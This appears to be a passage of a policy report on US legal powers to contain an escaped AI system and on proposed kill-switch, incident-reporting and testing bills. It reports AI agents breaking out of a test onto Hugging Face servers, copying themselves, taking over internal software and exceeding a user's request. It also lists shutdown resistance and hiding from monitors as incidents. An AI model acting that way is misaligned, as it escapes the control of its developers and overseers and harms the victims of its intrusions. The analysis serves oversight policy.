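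A less friendly country might refuse, or might not believe the American explanation. In *Infinite Potential*, one of RAND's Principals Committee exercises, players had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that they needed to know who or what was behind it before they could shape an international response. A foreign government could easily suspect that an American model attacking its companies was an American weapon. Evidence from the developer might persuade it otherwise, but would include details that the company and the Pentagon would rather keep secret.

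If diplomacy fails, the president can turn to the military. Congress has confirmed that the secretary of war may conduct cyber operations abroad, including secret ones, and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, would carry them out. The secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation. Cyber Command could try to disable the foreign server remotely, but doing so in an allied country without permission would cause a serious dispute, and many governments would consider it a violation of their sovereignty. Cyber Command generally could not do the same in Virginia, because the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the armed forces from enforcing the law at home.

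Cyber Command might want to use its own AI agents, because people may be too slow. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, warns that the government could lose control of these agents too. The stakes would be higher than in the Hugging Face case, because the government would have told its agents to attack real targets, and another country might retaliate.

### Hours 48 to 72: if the copies spread

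Suppose that by Wednesday copies of the AI system have reached hundreds of servers, and cloud companies are finding new copies faster than they can suspend them. The president would then consider using his powers over whole networks. He has several, but Congress wrote most of them to keep services running.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the US Code) comes closest to a power to shut down the internet. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can close any facility for wire communication or have the government take it over, with compensation for the owner. Another clause covers devices that emit radio waves, but it is of doubtful use against data centers.

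A judge would probably hesitate to question a president's claim that there is a threat of war, but the claim would be odd if the program had escaped from an American company by accident. Congress wrote the clause with telephone and telegraph lines in mind, and no president is publicly known to have used it on the internet. Closing a network would also cut off its lawful users, including the FBI, the cloud companies and the developer, who need it to coordinate their response.

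The Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department two emergency powers over electricity. Under section 202(c), the energy secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency, such as a shortage. The department has used this power to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. A utility could reasonably challenge an order to stop supplying one data center, because section 202(c) is meant for providing electricity rather than withholding it.

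Under section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, the president can declare a "grid security emergency" if a malicious electronic attack threatens the electricity system. The secretary can then order measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. This would help if the copies were attacking power companies, but it wouldn't obviously apply if they were only using electricity like any other customer. Lawyers might also argue about whether an attack that no human intended is "malicious".

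Cutting the power would be a slow way to shut down a large data center, because large data centers have batteries and diesel generators. An owner who wants to help can switch off a server much faster, so orders to cut power would mainly be useful when the owner refuses or can't be found.

Two laws would help people cope with the damage, though neither lets an official order anyone to switch off a computer. Under the Stafford Act, the president can declare an emergency, usually at a governor's request, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency can then send generators, supplies and money. Declaring a "major disaster" makes more aid available, but requires a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion. A failure of hospital computers might not qualify unless it caused one of these. Under a 2021 law, the homeland security secretary can also declare a "significant incident" and use a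 special fund to help victims of a cyberattack.

| Hours | Step | Power and who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Suspend the accounts | Cloud companies, under their contracts with customers | The FBI can only ask |
| 0–6 | Preserve records | Federal investigators, under the Stored Communications Act | Saves evidence but doesn't stop the model |
| 6–24 | Search and seize servers | Magistrate judges, under Rule 41 | Probable cause of a crime; conditions on reaching outside the district |
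| 6–24 | Protect federal networks | CISA, by emergency directive | Binds only civilian federal agencies |
| 24–48 | Stop the foreign copy by request | Dutch authorities, under Dutch law | Their consent and their legal grounds |
| 24–48 | Stop the foreign copy by force | President and secretary of war, through Cyber Command | Sovereignty of the other country; generally not usable at home |
| 48–72 | Close communications networks | President, under section 706 | War or threat of war; harms everyone on the network |
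| 48–72 | Direct the electricity supply | President and energy secretary, under the Federal Power Act | Meant to keep power on |
| 48–72 | Help people affected | President and homeland security secretary, under disaster and cyber incident laws | Provides aid, not shutdown orders |

In the mild version of the case, officials could plausibly stop all three copies within 72 hours, mostly through voluntary cooperation and ordinary warrants. Proving that there was no fourth copy would be much harder. OpenAI needed ten days in July to be sure about models on its own computers, and this search would have to extend to computers the developer doesn't own. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The 72 hours begin only when the developer calls, so they don't include any time the system ran unnoticed, which was up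 to eight weeks for the agent in the Medicare case.

### Could anything stop an AI that had spread worldwide?

Suppose instead that the copies are on computers in dozens of countries and pose a catastrophic threat. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He found that none was likely to be reliable.

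The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the 48 contiguous states with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a data center's walls might shield the computers inside. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people need to survive and to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

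Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but difficult, because the internet was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. Officials could try to disrupt the systems that route traffic, but they would need control over most of the largest network companies, many of them foreign. They could instead attack the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible, because nine of the 12 organizations that run the directory's central servers are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most of the internet would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting cables and exchange points would slow traffic without stopping it.

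Any of these methods would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. A shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies.

The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One idea is a program that copies itself widely and uses up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds the rogue copies and deletes them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage, but nobody has built them. An AI with enough freedom to beat a rogue system might also escape control. A hunter/killer AI could have an important advantage, since its operators could give it entire data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

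Releasing such a program on private computers would also raise a legal problem. The CFAA exempts law enforcement and intelligence work only if it is lawfully authorized, so the government would need authority from another law. A Rule 41 warrant might be enough for a hunter that removes a known program from damaged computers in the United States, but a magistrate judge seems very unlikely to approve a program designed to spread and consume resources wherever it can.

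Vermeer's study is preliminary and involved no experiments. Some of its estimates rest on his reading of a single chart in a 2010 report, and nobody can test what an electromagnetic pulse would do to modern data centers without setting one off. His overall conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, however, because each option would work only if several doubtful assumptions were all true. He concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all prevent one. He adds that when officials can identify specific targets, local measures such as cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better, which is a reason to act while the AI system is running on only three servers.

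### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control scenarios into those where recovery would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. In the first case, officials need a plan to contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. In the second, only work done beforehand to prevent such a scenario can help. For example, engineers could give people a physical means of shutting down power plants quickly, or build autonomous machines that don't run without a cryptographic key held by humans. Measures like these could make recovery possible, though still extremely costly.

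He also sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data center. Class 1 includes shutting down regions of the cloud or parts of the network. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity. He would reserve Class 2 for threats to humanity's survival and require approval from the highest political leaders. The warrants for Virginia and Oregon fall near the line between Class 0 and Class 1. Section 706 and the electricity laws come closest to authorizing Class 1 and Class 2 measures, but they fit poorly.

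The three-server case matches what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system becomes independent but before it has spread widely enough to survive the loss of a few machines. During this period, mild measures may still work, and American law is strongest because officials know where the servers are and the owners can help.

Gruetzemacher's advice on what to do next is harder to carry out. He argues that officials should keep containment measures in place until they have removed the threat, including any dormant copies. But emergency orders over the grid expire after 15 days unless renewed, and public pressure to restore a closed network would start within hours. He recognizes this pressure and recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown so that leaders can order one and keep it going.

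Officials can't tell during an emergency which side of his main distinction they are on. Recovery may look impossible because they haven't found the right measure yet, or it may look merely expensive because the AI is hiding. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to build in advance than for deciding what to do in an emergency. His agreement with Vermeer about the value of preparation is also less independent than it seems, since he builds on Vermeer's work and was a reviewer of the RAND paper.

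### Is existing law going unenforced?

Members of Congress argued about the legal side of this question at a December 2, 2026, hearing of the House Oversight Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) covered responses to cyber incidents involving AI. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies starting in January, while Republicans and industry groups complained that the government wasn't using its existing laws.

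White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members suggested current law might be enough. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the statutes on fraud and theft, fall short before considering new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors new technology, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work" and named the Federal Trade Commission as an agency that could do more. He said the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the sandboxes, set the goals and supervised the tests.

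Democrats drew a different lesson from the same human decisions. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies that build models capable of such break-ins must also secure the systems they run. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require developers to test models before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access.

Burlison and Chilson are right that the government has left some of its powers unused. No federal criminal charge or FTC lawsuit over an escaped agent is publicly known. Even a failed prosecution could show Congress where the law falls short. But the CFAA's intent requirement is an obstacle, as Johnson also notes. Chilson wants the law to hold operators responsible when they don't take reasonable care. That is a negligence standard, which victims normally use in civil lawsuits under state law, and negligence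 is much easier to prove than what a hacking conviction requires.

Enforcing existing law would also do little in the imaginary case. The threat of prosecution may make developers more careful, but prosecuting one wouldn't shut down a server in Oregon, and the threat could make a company's lawyers hesitate to let anyone call the FBI on Monday morning. Of the measures the witnesses discussed, Plummer's incident reports would help most in containing the system, because officials would start earlier.

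Burlison also warned that a rule may take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology will have changed. Prosecutors still use the CFAA, which Congress passed in 1986, before most people had heard of the internet, so a law can stay useful as technology changes. But the CFAA also supports Burlison's concern, because Congress wrote it assuming that a person would be behind every break-in. On December 10, a House Homeland Security subcommittee will hold a hearing, titled *Not If, But When*, on the country's readiness for a major incident.

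## What new shutdown and reporting powers are proposed, and what speaks for and against them?

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would give the government powers it lacked in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The main ones would require developers to report dangerous behavior, require them to submit models for testing, or let an official order a company to shut down a model. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would let only a judge block a model.

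California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required an off switch for AI models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Two members of Congress took up the idea again two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### A federal power to shut down a model

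Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order them to do so.

The bill covers models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a model released this year, because it earned nothing last year. CISA could clarify this in the yearly rules that update these definitions.

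Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down entirely. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

Homeland Security could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident, as long as it happened outside structured testing.

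1. The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting into its own weights without permission.

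The company would have 15 days to report such an incident. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

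A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no deadline for the court to rule.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the lower maximum is more than a company that barely meets the revenue test earns from its models, which is about $1.4 million a day.

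This bill would let officials suspend a model for all American users for 14 days, which existing laws don't clearly support. The order would not require a foreign threat, a shortage or a crime. Officials could act only after an incident, although one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as a power to act when a model poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". However, three of the four kinds of incident require no actual damage.

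### Would it have worked in 2026?

The text of the kill switch bill does not fit either the Hugging Face break-in or the June order against Anthropic well, though Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both. The office said that in the June order, Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law".

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two problems with applying the bill to the break-in. The break-in began during a structured test, which the bill excludes, and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer part of the test once they were on another company's servers, and that the bill applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, was also involved, though to a lesser extent. OpenAI's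 lawyers would dispute both points, possibly while the agents were still running.

In June, officials acted on a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Nobody had reported a death, major damage or a model resisting its overseers, so Homeland Security probably could not have treated the report as a covered incident under the bill. CISA could change by rule which companies and models the bill covers, but not which incidents. Congress could fix much of this by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their sandbox and by explicitly including unreleased models.

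The bill also depends heavily on CISA, which is short of staff and would have only 90 days after enactment to write the first rules.

### A duty to report to Washington

A shutdown power is of little use if officials don't know that something has happened. The US has no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran. State laws only partly address this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

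Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House in June, before the break-in. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers pose significant risks. Those developers would have to report an incident within seven days of learning of it or reasonably believing it had happened, or sooner if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

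The bill would require developers to report more than completed attacks. They would have to report a model that tried to deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist a shutdown or gain unauthorized access. They would also report thefts of model weights, some serious attempts at theft, and newly discovered abilities that could greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or the automation of AI research. Near misses would count if only luck or another outside circumstance prevented serious harm.

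Behavior that appears solely because a test was designed to provoke it is exempt if the model is not in use and would be unlikely to do something similar in use. OpenAI had designed its July tests to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape, so the exemption probably would not have applied. If Commerce had classed the research model as risky, OpenAI would have had until early June to report the agent that its staff saw on the internet in late May. It would have had until July 12, the day after the Hugging Face break-in began, to report the takeover of its internal software discovered on July 5. The first report would have given officials several weeks to ask questions, but the second would have come too late unless the faster deadline applied.

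To encourage candor, the bill would keep reports out of court cases and bar governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer. Officials could still use them to prevent a danger, and could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day on a developer that broke the reporting rules. This is a reasonable trade, since prosecutors could use evidence they found independently. But a state official who learned of a serious failure from a report might need to find independent evidence of it before acting against the company.

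Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about urgent reports within 48 hours. The bill does not require anyone to tell the victim, and the main failure in the Australian Medicare case was that nobody did. It also does not set up a body to investigate incidents. GovAI considers independent investigation essential, and notes that the reviews of the Hugging Face case were voluntary and too narrow to answer some important questions.

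Reporting may be the easiest proposal for the administration to accept. Its AI task force has already said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer recounts, and Moran's bill would back that demand with fines. Hoefer argues that people will handle AI harms better with a shared factual record. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would have NIST develop standards for tracking AI agents and verifying who built and operates them (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). These standards might help victims, such as a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network, learn whom to contact.

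### A duty to let the government test

The early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. In September 2025, before the order, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory program. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

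The duty would apply once a company took steps to start a training run, so testers could examine a research model that the company never planned to release. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the voluntary framework clearly provides for such testing. But the senators' proposal would not let the Energy Department block a model because of its test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release the model and keep using it internally whatever the tests showed. The department would report the risks, recommend ways to contain them, and give Congress options for long-term oversight, including possible nationalization. The program would end after seven years.

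Handing the weights of the most powerful models to the government would create an obvious target for spies. But the Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and the bill would let it request weights without requiring it to collect them every time.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have also called for mandatory testing in a joint letter. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks in October.

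The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely on independent auditors instead of government laboratories. Its biggest problem is that, as introduced in July, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, but she had not published the text when Broadband Breakfast reported on it late that month.

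### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge first

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

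Commerce would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

Safety advocates attacked the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and thought it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

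The draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but it would let them certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examine, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim writes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

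Anthropic had taken a bolder position earlier in the year, writing in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have authority to block dangerous deployments "beyond what exists in current law". That is hard to reconcile with the draft, which would probably have forced Commerce to go to court in June instead of sending a letter. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worries more about the government treating it unfairly than about the government being unable to restrain the industry.

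The company had reason for that fear after the export order and its fight with the Pentagon. Requiring a judge's approval is less extreme than critics suggest, because judges can act within a day in an emergency and prosecutors already need warrants to seize servers. The draft is weak because it combines that requirement with such a high threshold. An AI agent might be copying itself across the country before officials could prove that a billion dollars of damage was imminent.

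Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

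### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

A more modest proposal would add AI to the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, such as energy, banking and health care. Each sector has a lead agency that assesses its risks, shares information with its companies and helps them during incidents. AI developers have no lead agency of their own, so the designation would settle which office deals with them day to day.

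It would not give that office power to shut anything down. When the homeland security secretary designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, some state officials feared a federal takeover, but the designation mainly brought them voluntary help with security. The main benefit would therefore be clearer responsibility, but only if the president chose an agency with enough experts.

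| Proposal | Gap it would fill | Who could act | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No clear power to stop a domestic model | Homeland Security, through CISA | Tests, and probably unreleased models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No federal duty to report dangerous behavior | Commerce | Shutdowns, notice to victims, independent investigations |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No compulsory government testing | Energy Department | What happens when a model does badly |
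| FRONTIER Act | No compulsory outside audits | Independent auditors | Whether stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | No fixed legal process for blocking a model | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Risks that are serious but not yet imminent |
| Critical infrastructure designation | No lead agency for AI developers | The agency chosen to lead the sector | Any power to give orders |

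### What could pass

Lieu wants the House to act on the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. He told Bloomberg Government that it was "a common sense idea" that could pass then. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by the end of the session, he will have to introduce it again.

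He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers and his House colleagues have elected him to their fourth-highest post. But President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Having a Republican sponsor doesn't guarantee success either. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down. The same month, Semafor reported that the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

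### Who decides, what they switch off, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) ask who should be able to trigger a shutdown, what it should shut off, and when it is justified. They call the present answers "dangerously unclear".

The bills differ on who decides. Lieu and Moran would give the decision to a cabinet secretary, while Anthropic would give it to a judge. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI argues that officials should decide, because every second counts and a regulator might need to stop several companies' models at once. It also imagines a developer that notices a serious problem in a competitor's model and needs hours or days to reach the right person there. But a quick decision helps only if it is right, and CISA would be judging evidence about a model that the developer understands far better.

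"Switching off an AI" can mean anything from suspending one account to ending a service worldwide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that lets customers stop a single request, one agent or everything on their account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The Kill Switch Act would allow a similar range of measures, and its requirement that action be proportionate should steer officials toward the smallest one that works.

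The bill is less convincing on when the government should act. The OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option was arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which would count as a loss of control under the bill. Supporters can answer that a national shutdown would clearly be a disproportionate response. Still, narrowing the definition would be safer than relying on a future secretary's restraint.

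### Could an administration use it against companies it dislikes?

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company, and a federal judge found in August that Pentagon officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary who ordered a shutdown would also decide the first appeal, and the company would lose its customers while it waited for a decision. A vague definition of loss of control would make it easier for officials to find a pretext.

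Supporters reply that the government already has such a power and uses it without clear rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the June order showed the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. A statute that lists the incidents it covers, requires a report to Congress and grants a right of appeal would improve on a letter with no criteria.

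That reply is less persuasive because the bill would leave the old power in place, so an administration that could not meet the new conditions could still send another export control letter. Anthropic's draft would prevent that, which is one of its merits. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting Homeland Security act immediately but making the order lapse after a few days unless a judge approved it.

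### Hospitals and others that depend on a model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could disrupt organizations that rely on the model. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that the switch itself would cause a disaster. A central switch could attract hackers, since anyone who gained control of it could cut off thousands of organizations at once.

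Lieu and Moran's bill addresses part of the problem. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, and could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an older model. In June, Anthropic's older models kept running, so its customers could use those instead. But the bill does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm to users before issuing each order. Such a requirement would add little delay if hospitals and utilities had already told CISA which models they couldn't do without.

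### Models that are already somewhere else

A developer can switch off a service it runs, but not copies of its model on other people's machines. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang raise a related problem with reporting rules that cover only frontier developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can run locally could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself and adapts as it goes. No large developer would be operating that worm, so an order to a large developer would not stop it.

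Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather have mandatory monitoring than a shutdown power. He told NBC News that AI systems can't yet take over computers by themselves and resist being switched off. But the government could have both, and officials would need a shutdown power if monitoring revealed something alarming.

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can reasonably argue that officials could act before a model copied itself anywhere, because the bill already counts a model as out of control if it gets into its own weights without permission. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would run only with valid authorization, so a model that had already escaped could not use them without it. This would not affect the many chips already in use without that feature, and whoever issued the authorizations would hold a great deal of power.

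### Competition with China

Opponents of regulation fear that it will slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Customers might also prefer a foreign model that Washington can't switch off, as five senators argued about the June order. Supporters answer that safety makes a product easier to sell. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win customers in riskier fields.

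Supporters and opponents are both making predictions with little evidence. The switch should cost little for companies that host their own models, since they can already cut off users and OpenAI has built a system to halt its training runs. The revenue threshold would spare start-ups. Uncertainty about when officials will use the power would cost companies more, but Congress could reduce it by clearly defining when the power applies.

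### Why build the powers before a crisis?

The Institute for Law & AI argues for creating legal powers and information channels before anyone knows exactly which danger will arrive. Officials don't have to use every power they have, and creating a new one during an emergency is slow. CISA has already spent more than four years on its cyber reporting rule.

Critics of strong government can reasonably answer that officials are tempted to use powers they hold in reserve. That objection applies much less to a reporting duty, because a report to Commerce takes nothing offline. Officials who receive such reports for a year or two will also know better which incidents justify a shutdown. Congress could therefore pass the reporting duty first, but it would risk an incident in the meantime that requires an order nobody has clear authority to give.
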